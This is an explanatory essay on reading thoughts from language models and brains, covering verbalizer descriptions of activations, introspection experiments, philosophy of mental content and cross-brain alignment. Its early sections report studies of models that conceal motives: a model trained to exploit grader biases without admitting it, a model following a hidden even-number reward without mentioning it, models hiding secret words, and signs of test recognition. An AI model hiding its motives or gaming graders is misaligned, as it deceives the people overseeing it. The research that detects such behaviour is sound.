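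This worked about half the time, and the model then usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house". Some lines were strange, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme when the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when they made it at the layer where earlier work had found the planning.

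The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt, which holds background instructions, contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

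### Finding a hidden motive

The descriptions can also help reveal what a model conceals. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the biases of the systems that grade AI models, then trained it to exploit those biases without admitting it. For example, it learned to put chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor without access to the training data then had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for studying the model's activations.

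This is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. It is also uncertain whether the verbalizer got the motive from the activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented documents, and the motive might have come from those traces instead.

Experiments with secret words help to rule this out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models that researchers had trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The verbalizers came from the unaltered models, so they could not have learned in advance which word was secret, but their descriptions contained it at 14 to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted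 the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that a verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the word most often at the start of the model's turn, before the model had given any hints that could reveal it. This is good evidence that the descriptions can contain information from inside the model that appears nowhere in the text.

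### The white jacket

Much of the content of the descriptions is false. The verbalizer's description of the rabbit couplet included a quoted line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Its description of a passage about Korean history included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false details were usually related to the topic, and that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Further training did not make false claims rarer.

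Training may not remove false claims from a verbalizer's descriptions, because most individual claims seem to have little effect on the reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this on a publicly released verbalizer by changing one claim at a time. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a clear difference to the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the gist.

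Dingeto also built small artificial worlds in which the correct description was always known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in these worlds, using false statements as signals, much as two spies might agree that "the weather is fine" means "the train is late". A separately trained reconstructor got little use from these signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing test found little sign of such codes in Claude. But the test might miss a code that uses the ordinary meaning of a false statement, because a paraphrase keeps that meaning.

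Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded accurate statements. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could improve the reconstructions while making the descriptions less useful for some purposes, such as finding out how a model had solved a maths problem.

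### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the score measures how well a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the model is doing. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the link to those words, in which case the score would be the same even if the claim about the model's decision were false or missing.

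In the editing experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did, which seems to answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but deny that it supports the score. The new word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and the model's behaviour, not the quality of the reconstruction, showed what that activation did. They add that the altered state might be a record of the instructions, or just a tendency to give certain answers, rather than a belief about rewards.

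The experiments also don't show that the model was representing a reward before the edit. Adding the difference between "penalty" and "reward" might push it towards odd numbers either way, just as telling Ruth that the pharmacy has moved would change where she walks, whatever she had been thinking about. The edits are therefore better evidence that the reconstructor can write a thought into a model than that the verbalizer can read one out. This objection applies less to the earlier experiment that swapped a spider for an ant. That experiment exchanged two amounts already present in the activation, so it would have done little if the model had not been representing a spider.

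The gap matters most when there is no other way to check what the model believed. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that these signs tended to become less common when they made test prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way.

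*Would this change your answer?* (2026) provides some support for their view. It tested whether verbalizers and similar tools help to predict which changes to a prompt will change a model's behaviour, and found that they helped no more than reading the conversation. Even for features of a prompt that did affect behaviour, the descriptions stated that one thing caused another in only 0.6% of cases. They often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but not that they were connected.

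Descriptions can still suggest hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Šekrst and Geld would like every description to separate the part that identifies a state from the part that explains its role, and to label the explanation a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the model.

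### Asking the model

If verbalizers are unreliable, it might seem better to ask the model what it is thinking. But a model may not be able to report everything it represents. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge from a piece of writing how old its author was, when it was written or what the author's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read a verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. (A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than Qwen from the document alone.)

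In 2025, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly. He injected concepts into a model's activations and asked the model what it detected, a method later used in the Jacobian lens research. Claude models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. But naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread whatever it is asked.

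Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. If the model could partly tell which concept the researchers had injected, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but they weren't.

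Other results also suggest that noticing an injection and naming it are separate. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector before the model began its answer, the model noticed the injection about as often, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model notices something unusual and then guesses what it is. People can do something similar. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

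Some of Qwen's yes answers had little to do with introspection. At one setting, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it detected an injected thought, which is why Lederman and Mahowald still think it has a limited ability to introspect.

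In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had done well on the original test often reported these as injected thoughts. When the models had to choose between a strange prompt, an injection and neither, they could not reliably tell a strange prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could pass the original test without any introspection, by reporting an injection whenever an activation was unusually large.

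They found a similar problem with studies that ask models to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers did about as well as the models when given only the initial numbers for the words in the input, before the model had processed them, so the models could have been responding to the text rather than to their own states.

There is some evidence that models sense more than a vague disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that three models could pick out, more often than chance, which of ten words had received an injection. They did poorly when researchers replaced the word with the concept's name, so they weren't just finding the word that looked out of place. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the choice of concept also matters in Google's Gemma 3 27B, where the concept's vector alone explained 44%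 of the variation in how often the model noticed the concept.

Gemma may also be able to identify some injected concepts. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, Gemma named the injected concept 31% of the time when researchers asked about its thoughts, but only 3% when they injected the concept without asking. A smaller Qwen model detected 61% of injections when asked but named only 3% of the concepts, fewer than when researchers didn't ask about its thoughts. The ability to identify what has been put into a model's activations seems to vary between models.

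All of these tests use planted thoughts. If models mostly detect that something is unusual, they may be much worse at reporting the thoughts they have while answering a question normally, because those wouldn't stand out.

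## Does brain activity alone fix what a thought is about?

Researchers can record every number in a language model. Suppose they could record Ruth's brain just as completely, neuron by neuron, at twenty to six. Blurred scans and unrecorded cells would no longer be a problem. But a mind reader could still fail if the content of her thought depended partly on something outside her brain.

### Wittgenstein's seeds

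The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein found it entirely natural to suppose that nothing in the brain corresponds to thinking, in which case nobody could read thoughts from even a perfect recording of brain activity. According to Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*, he dictated these remarks to a typist in late 1947. They also appear in *Zettel*, a collection of his notes, as sections 608 to 610.

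Wittgenstein accepted that impulses travel outwards from the brain when someone talks or writes. He asked why this orderly system had to continue further in, and whether the order might instead come out of chaos. He compared thoughts to plants whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant as the parent, though nothing in the seed corresponds to that plant. A botanist could not predict what would grow by examining such a seed, and would have to find out which plant it came from. Wittgenstein also asked why, when someone recognises a man after many years and remembers his name, the first meeting must have left a trace in the nervous system.

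These remarks describe a possibility but give no evidence that brains work this way, and later research counts against it. Real seeds contain DNA. Researchers have triggered a mouse's fear memory by shining light on marked cells, and decoders can pick out words from brain activity, so at least some thoughts and memories have physical counterparts.

The point about history is harder to dismiss. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Suppose identical twins work at Ruth's pharmacy, and she has met only one of them. When she thinks that the pharmacist was kind to her, she is thinking of the one she met. Her mental picture fits both men equally well, so it can't be what makes her thought about him rather than his brother.

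### Cracking the brain's code

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), which he reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Daniel Dennett examined the idea that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a code that scientists might crack. He found the idea tempting but suspected that it was incoherent, though he admitted he could not prove this.

He illustrated its appeal with the example of Sam, a respected art critic who buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are bad and be acting out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him to their faults. He would say and do the same things either way for the rest of his life. Most of us feel that he must really believe one thing or the other. If his brain contained written beliefs, a scientist could learn the code from the beliefs Sam admits to and then read what he thinks of the paintings.

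Dennett set six conditions for such a code. It needs a grammar, so that a scientist who has learned part of it can read new sentences. Different sentences must differ physically, and instruments must be able to detect the differences. The sentences must fit the person's life and behaviour and mostly be consistent with one another. Finally, something in the brain must read them and use them to control behaviour. Researchers had found signals in locusts that accurately encoded wing position, but the insects flew just as well when random signals replaced them, so an observer may be able to read information that the animal never uses.

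A brain could also carry information in a code with no grammar. A row of nine light bulbs has 2⁹ = 512 patterns of on and off, enough to represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, anyone who knows the rule can read a pattern they have never seen. If someone assigns the patterns at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but a reader has to learn each pattern separately. The brain's code for words is easier to learn than a random one, because words with related meanings produce related patterns. We can't infer from this whether the code for Sam's opinion of his son's work is as easy to learn.

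### A brother in Cleveland

Anyone who could read brain writing should also be able to write it. Dennett imagined a scientist who rewires the brain of Tom, an only child, to add the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". Later, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings. Tom says he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

Tom might be astonished at what he has just said and take it back, in which case the supposed belief disappears as soon as he thinks about it. Or he might insist that he is an only child and also has an older brother, in which case he is repeating a sentence that he doesn't seem to understand. The scientist hasn't given him a belief in either case. In a Big Think video, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett adds that Tom might start inventing details, saying that his brother is called Alfonso and drives a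 taxi. Tom might then believe that he has a brother, but he would have acquired many other beliefs too.

Dennett concludes that beliefs "come in systems", a view called holism. To believe that he has an older brother, Tom must believe that this person is male and was born before him. He must also stop believing that his parents had only one child, and he needs some explanation of why he doesn't remember growing up with a brother.

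Tom's example is extreme because the new belief contradicts so much of what he knows about his own life. If Ruth learned that the pharmacy now closes at seven, she would have to change very few of her other beliefs. So Tom's example shows that a belief needs other beliefs around it, but not that a scientist could never add one to a mind that already had the others.

Holism implies that a mind reader who found a sentence in someone's brain would also need to know how that person used it. Dennett had a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* stuck in his head, which says that Balzac got married in Berditchev. He had deliberately not looked it up, and he did not count it as one of his beliefs, though he would have given it as his answer if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac got married.

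### From judgments to beliefs

A brain doesn't have room to store a sentence for every belief, so it might store a core set and deduce the rest when needed. But the mechanism that makes the deductions also needs information about what follows from what. If it stored that information as sentences, it would need another mechanism to use them, and so on without end. Dennett inferred that the brain must store at least some information in another form.

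He thought brain writing was more plausible for occurrent thoughts, which he called judgments, than for beliefs. Someone watching a shell game always has a belief about which shell hides the pea, but it seems unlikely that their brain keeps writing and erasing sentences about it. If asked, they may have to work out how to put the belief into words, and the words may be more definite than the belief was. A judgment, by contrast, already consists of particular words. People also make judgments one at a time, so a brain with a grammar could form any of infinitely many judgments without storing them all.

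Even so, reading Sam's judgments would not settle what he believed. A scan might show that his last thought was that he had fathered a great artist, but he could have been deceiving himself. Dennett therefore questioned the assumption that made brain writing attractive, which was that one account of Sam's beliefs must be the true one. If both accounts explain everything Sam does, there may be no fact about which is true.

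### Patterns in what people do

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, held that beliefs are patterns in people's behaviour rather than sentences in the brain, and that we can find these patterns by treating people as rational agents. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use to make accurate predictions, though nobody expects to find one by cutting an object open. In the same way, we can predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them, because we assume they see it and don't want it to hit them. Predicting this from photons and neurotransmitters would be hopeless.

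Dennett explained when such a pattern is real using a picture of 900 black or white dots. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Suppose each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, except for nine dots in the whole picture that are the wrong colour. Specifying the position of one dot takes about ten bits, so we can describe the picture with a short rule and about 90 bits of exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

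Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in inner sentences, would say that the pattern in behaviour comes from a matching pattern in the brain. Dennett replied that many small processes could produce that pattern without containing a copy of it. He suggested that beliefs look sharply separate partly because people report them in words, which are separate items.

Two descriptions can leave out different details and be equally good. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her behaviour correctly. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither can find a way to improve his predictions. Dennett thought there might then be no further fact about which set of beliefs was really hers.

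He admitted that a close look at Ella's brain just before she acted would favour whichever observer was about to be right. But he said that both observers had chosen to ignore such details to keep their descriptions simple. This is a reasonable answer if their disagreements are scattered and minor, but it is less convincing in Sam's case. Suppose a decoder trained on Sam's honest opinions of hundreds of other paintings classified his response to his son's work as "bad". This wouldn't prove that he was lying, but it would be evidence his behaviour could not provide.

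### Water on another planet

Holism allows that a complete recording of Tom's brain would settle what he believes, but externalism doesn't, because it holds that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the head. Philosophers often express externalism as the claim that the contents of thoughts don't supervene on what is inside the thinker. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* explains that one kind of state supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does too.

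The best-known argument comes from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and its inhabitants call it "water", but it is a different chemical, which he called XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows this chemistry. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has the same feelings and inner monologue as his double on Twin Earth. According to Putnam, Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O, while his double's refers to XYZ. If Oscar saw a glass of XYZ and called it "water", he would be wrong.

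The argument depends on what people in 1750 meant by "water". Putnam thought they meant whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their lakes, even if they didn't know what made it the same. A critic could say they meant any clear, drinkable liquid of that sort, so each man's word applied to both chemicals. Another problem is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's double can't be an exact physical copy if his planet has none.

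Putnam's other example avoids the second problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his ideas of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell the difference. A double in a community that had swapped the two words would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

### Arthritis in the thigh

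Putnam's examples are mainly about words. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, used a similar argument about thoughts, which has three steps:

1. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it in his wrists for years. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction.
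2. Now imagine that the man's body and experiences had been exactly the same up to that appointment, but that other people had used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that imagined community, the word does not mean arthritis. The man has never acquired the idea of arthritis, so he has no beliefs about it. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is expressing a different belief.

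The man's brain is the same in both cases, but what he believes is different. In the first case his belief is false, and in the second it may be true.

The man seems to have been trying to think about the same disease as everyone else, and to have got it wrong. When the doctor corrects him, he gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Someone could object that he had his own idea of arthritis all along, which covered his thigh, so that his belief was true in both cases. But then we would expect him to tell the doctor that they were using the word differently.

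According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge's view differs from Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head. Burge holds that meanings can be in the head, but that what makes them the meanings they are is partly outside it. Similarly, a banknote can be in a purse, but it is genuine only because of who printed it, and no one could tell it from a perfect forgery by examining the paper.

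The same point applies to two people on Earth. Suppose a woman in another town has a brain in exactly the same state as Ruth's, and lives near a pharmacy that looks exactly like Ruth's. Both women think "the pharmacy closes at six", but each is thinking about her own pharmacy. If Ruth's closes at six and the other closes at seven, only Ruth is right. A mind reader given recordings of both brains, with no information about where they came from, could not tell which woman was right or which pharmacy either had in mind.

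### Does this protect mental privacy?

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data, and campaigners elsewhere have called for "neurorights" to stop machines from reading people's minds. Rainey (2025), in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, argues that talk of mind reading misdescribes the danger. If a thought's content depends on the world as well as the brain, a decoder can only predict what someone is thinking, not read it from the brain like words on a page. Rainey concludes that the technology does not, strictly speaking, infringe mental privacy in a new way, and that new rights seem unnecessary if access to brain data and its use are controlled.

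Rainey aims only to raise enough doubt about whether brain data can settle what someone is thinking, not to prove externalism. Besides Putnam's and Burge's arguments, Rainey uses Andy Clark and David Chalmers's proposal that a mind can extend into objects. If Ruth writes a pharmacy's opening hours in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory, the notebook may be part of her belief that the pharmacy closes at six, and a brain scan would not show that part.

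Rainey thinks the main harm is that an employer or a court might trust a model's prediction over the person's own account. The risk is real, especially since a decoder can produce fluent sentences when it has little evidence. But externalism gives people less privacy than Rainey suggests. Someone who steals Ruth's diary also needs to know which pharmacy she means, but they have still invaded her privacy. A police officer who scans her brain will usually know where she lives and what language she speaks, so Putnam's argument would give her little protection if the officer correctly decoded a plan to rob the pharmacy.

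### What the two Oscars share

One reply to externalism is that the two Oscars have something in common. Putnam distinguished narrow psychological states, which require only that the person exists, from wide ones, which require something else to exist too. Being jealous of someone is wide, because that someone has to exist. Defenders of narrow content hold that thoughts have a second kind of content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker.

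One way to define narrow content is as a rule that gives a thought's ordinary content in each setting. For example, when Ruth and the woman in the other town say "it is raining here", they use "here" according to the same rule, but it picks out a different town for each of them. Similarly, Oscar and his double would have one rule for "water", which gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Sharing this rule would explain why both men reach for a glass when they are thirsty. A perfect recording might then be enough to work out the rule, even if it could not show what the thought was about.

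Such a rule is hard to put into words, though. We might try "the clear liquid in the lakes around here", but the meanings of "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on how other people use them. Putnam was sceptical about limiting psychology to narrow states because he thought three centuries of attempts to do so had failed.

### Decoders and their surroundings

A more practical reply is that real decoders never work from brain activity alone. Tang and colleagues trained their decoder on scans of people listening to stories, so it learned which patterns went with which English words for each person. Those words got their meanings from the community that the researchers and listeners shared. If researchers on Twin Earth trained a decoder on Oscar's double, it would also produce the word "water", and they would correctly take this to mean XYZ. Only someone on Earth who didn't know where the output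 came from would misinterpret it.

In *Against Neural Philosophy Of Mind* (2020), Raymond Tallis raises a more radical objection, that nerve impulses are just physical events and cannot be about anything by themselves. He compares them to a puddle, which can reflect a cloud without referring to it. Even if he is right, someone who knows how reflections work and where the puddle is can learn a lot about the cloud by looking at the puddle. Similarly, a decoder needs brain activity to be reliably connected to what a person is thinking, which is possible whether or not the activity has a meaning of its own.

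Wittgenstein's botanist similarly had to know a seed's history. But general training provides only general context, so a decoder that has learned Ruth's pattern for "pharmacy" from podcasts has no information about which pharmacy she uses.

| What a mind reader wants to know | Could a perfect recording and a trained decoder be enough? | What else might be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which words Ruth is saying silently | Yes | Nothing |
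| What shape or colour she is picturing | Probably | Nothing |
| Who did what to whom in her thought | Probably, if the decoder has learned how her brain marks roles | Nothing for the roles, but more to identify the people |
| Which pharmacy or pharmacist she means | Often not | Where she has been and whom she has met |
| Which liquid, tree or disease she is thinking about | Not if externalism is right | What is in her surroundings and how her community uses the word |
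| Whether she believes something or is deceiving herself | Perhaps | How she behaves over time, though there may be no definite answer |

The cases in the first three rows are still hard in practice. An article in The Conversation on neural implants and AI points out that a mind reader would have to distinguish seeing a red rose from smelling one, imagining one, or thinking that red roses are your mother's favourite. Better sensors and more training data could help with this, but they would not identify the right pharmacist if Ruth's brain would be in the same state whichever twin had served her.

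Some mental states also depend on whether the thinker is right. Ruth can know that the pharmacy closes at six only if it does, and she can remember being there only if she was. In this sense of remembering, the mice with an implanted false memory did not remember being shocked in the safe chamber. A mind reader might learn from Ruth's brain alone that she is certain about the closing time, but would have to check when the pharmacy closes to find out whether she knows it.

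## Do different minds use the same code?

Suppose a decoder has learned which patterns occur in Ruth's brain when she thinks about the pharmacy, the bakery and football. Omar uses the same pharmacy, so "the pharmacy" means the same place to both of them. The decoder could still fail on him if, as Lupyan and Clark claim, thoughts have no common format.

Nothing about a pharmacy determines which neurons respond to it. Omar's brain developed separately, partly by chance, and he learned about pharmacies on different visits. Two artificial networks that start from different random weights also develop different patterns. This doesn't harm either network, because its later layers learn to use whatever patterns its earlier layers produce.

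### Meaning as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a pattern's meaning depends on its position among the network's other patterns. If patterns are points in a space with one dimension for each unit, as in the colour example, patterns with similar meanings lie close together. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out that this would help explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

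Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody could compare such positions across minds. On Churchland's view, two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space, so we need to know when Ruth's space is the same as Omar's. The two spaces must have the same number of dimensions, and each dimension must stand for the same thing in both. To establish that Ruth's first dimension and Omar's both stand for, say, how healthy something is, we would already need a way to tell when two people's states have the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again". They also thought the view made every concept's meaning depend on every other's, in which case people who differed about anything could never share a thought.

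Laakso and Cottrell accept that meaning depends on relations between concepts, but they deny that we have to compare dimensions. We can instead measure the distances between Ruth's patterns and check whether the distances between Omar's patterns are the same, even if the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

### A quarter turn

Suppose Ruth and Omar each represent three concepts as patterns of activity across two units. Each unit's activity is measured relative to its resting level, so it can be negative. Omar's patterns are Ruth's rotated by 90 degrees.

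| Concept | Ruth's pattern | Omar's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Bakery | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Football | (−1, 4) | (−4, −1) |

If we copied Ruth's pattern for football directly into Omar, he would think of the pharmacy. A decoder trained on Ruth would report football whenever Omar thought of the pharmacy.

The distances match, though. In both people, the pharmacy is 1.4 from the bakery and 5.8 from football, and the bakery is 4.5 from football.

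Now suppose we know both people's patterns for the pharmacy and the bakery, and then record (−4, −1) from Omar. Only one linear map, (*x*, *y*) → (*y*, −*x*), turns both of his known patterns into Ruth's. It turns the new pattern into (−1, 4), which is Ruth's pattern for football, so we have read a thought we had never seen Omar think before. The pharmacy alone would not have been enough, because a mirror reflection also turns Omar's pharmacy pattern into Ruth's, but it would turn his football pattern into (1, −4), the opposite of hers.

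Real recordings are noisy, so no rotation fits every pair exactly, and we have to look for the best one. We put Omar's known patterns in a table X and Ruth's in a table Y, with one row for each item and one column for each dimension. We want the rotation R that makes the total squared difference ‖XR − Y‖² as small as possible. Rotating X does not change the lengths of its rows, so this is the same as making the dot products between the rows of XR and Y add up to as much as possible. The solution has two steps:

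XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The first step is a singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into a rotation (U), a stretch (Σ) and another rotation (Vᵀ). Multiplying the two rotations without the stretch gives the best R. For our two known pairs, R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the map we found above. Researchers usually subtract the average pattern from each table beforehand. Those who want to rule out mirror reflections reverse the sign of the last column of U whenever R would otherwise include one.

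A map that could also stretch and skew the patterns would fit the known pairs at least as well. But with 1,000 voxels, such a map contains a million numbers, so it can easily fit the noise. *DuoJEPA* (2026), a study of translation between image and text models, checks how well a rotation fits by chance. It fits a rotation with one scale factor to real pairs of patterns, and another to shuffled pairs.

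### What matching distances can show

Laakso and Cottrell tested their idea on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the same measurements of light in one of four formats, and the researchers compared networks with different formats to species with different senses. For each network, they calculated the distance between every pair of internal patterns, then correlated these distances with those from other networks.

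The correlations were above 0.87 for networks that used the same format, and above 0.8 across three of the formats. The distances between inputs were already similar in those three formats, which makes the second result less surprising. The fourth format numbered the samples in order, and its networks matched the others less well. Changing the number of internal units from three to ten made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.93. In that experiment, however, the correlation between the numbered format and a more natural one was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

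To compare distances, they had to know which sample had produced each pattern. Without this information, matching patterns by their distances can be ambiguous. In the earlier network with two units for red, green and blue, all three arrows are equally far apart. Turning the sheet by a third of a circle puts red where green was and leaves every distance the same, so we can't tell from the distances alone which arrow is red. Ruth's three concepts are easier to match because the distances between them are all different.

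Fodor and Lepore also raised what they called the collateral information problem, which *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* applies to Laakso and Cottrell's method. People with different histories know different things about the same object. If Omar once had a painful injection at the pharmacy, his pattern for the pharmacy may be closer to his pattern for pain than Ruth's is to hers. A correlation measures how much the distances between their patterns differ overall, but it doesn't show whether they mean different things by "pharmacy" or mean the same thing and have different memories of it.

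Matching distances can also mislead us about what a system represents. If every round object in a test is red and every square one is blue, a system that detects only colour will have the same distances as one that detects only shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trace some contradictory findings about brains and artificial networks to this kind of mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure does not determine what a system represents, as in the case of the two women with identical brains who were thinking about different pharmacies.

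### Moving a decoder between people

In 2008, Tom Mitchell and colleagues predicted fMRI patterns for nouns from how often each noun occurs near 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "push", in a huge collection of text. They fitted a separate model for each of nine people. After training on 58 nouns, a model could match two new nouns to their scans 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of the links the models learned were similar across people, such as one between "eat" and an area involved in taste. This similarity and the atlas by Huth and colleagues both suggest that brains share a rough layout.

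The finer patterns are harder to compare because the same spot in two brains contains different neurons. James Haxby and colleagues (2011) used rotations to line these patterns up, a method they called hyperalignment. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, so they could match any two viewers' patterns moment by moment. They fitted the rotations to one half of the film and tested them on the other. By comparing a person's scan with other people's, they could tell which 18-second stretch the person was watching about 70% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when they aligned the brains by anatomy alone. With the same rotations, a classifier trained on other people's scans identified the faces and objects a person was seeing about as well as one trained on the person's own scans.

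*Through their eyes* describes a similar transfer for a system that reconstructs pictures from scans. Researchers trained the system on one person, aligned other people's scans with that person's using 952 pictures they had all seen, and then reconstructed new pictures from the other people's scans.

The language decoder that Tang and colleagues built in 2023 barely worked on new people. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) trained decoders on reference participants, then used responses to stories or films to align a new person's brain with theirs. The full study, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Huth and Tang, 2025), tested whether this could work without any language data from the new person, who only had to watch silent films for about an hour. The decoder's output was still related in meaning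 to the stories the person later heard. When a storyteller described being a waitress in an ice cream parlour, it produced a passage about a boring job taking orders, which kept the gist but left out the ice cream.

*Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* reports using silent films in a similar way to work out which parts of a new person's brain respond to which meanings. This could help with children and people who have trouble understanding speech.

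Alignment doesn't make people interchangeable. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people, concludes that a speech decoder gains more from extra recordings of one person than from recordings of more people.

### Drift

Even one brain may not keep the same code over time. Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that responds to smells. A decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days because the same odours now activated different cells. Smelling an odour every day slowed this change, which neuroscientists call representational drift.

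Alignment can help here too. Juan Gallego and colleagues (2020) recorded from movement areas in monkeys for up to two years. The signals from individual neurons changed a lot, partly because electrodes lose some cells and pick up others, but the patterns shared across many neurons kept much the same shape. After the researchers aligned the patterns from different days, a decoder trained on an early day worked almost as well on a later day as one newly trained on that day's recordings.

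If the neural patterns for human concepts drift as those for smells do in mice, Ruth could believe for years that the pharmacy closes at six while the pattern that carries her belief gradually changed. A decoder for her brain would need new pairs of known patterns from time to time, much as it would for a new person.

### A common code for AI models?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same reality, and a network that learns enough about either might recover the same structure. The paper suggests that larger models converge because fewer representations work well as the number of tasks grows, and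 because training favours simple solutions.

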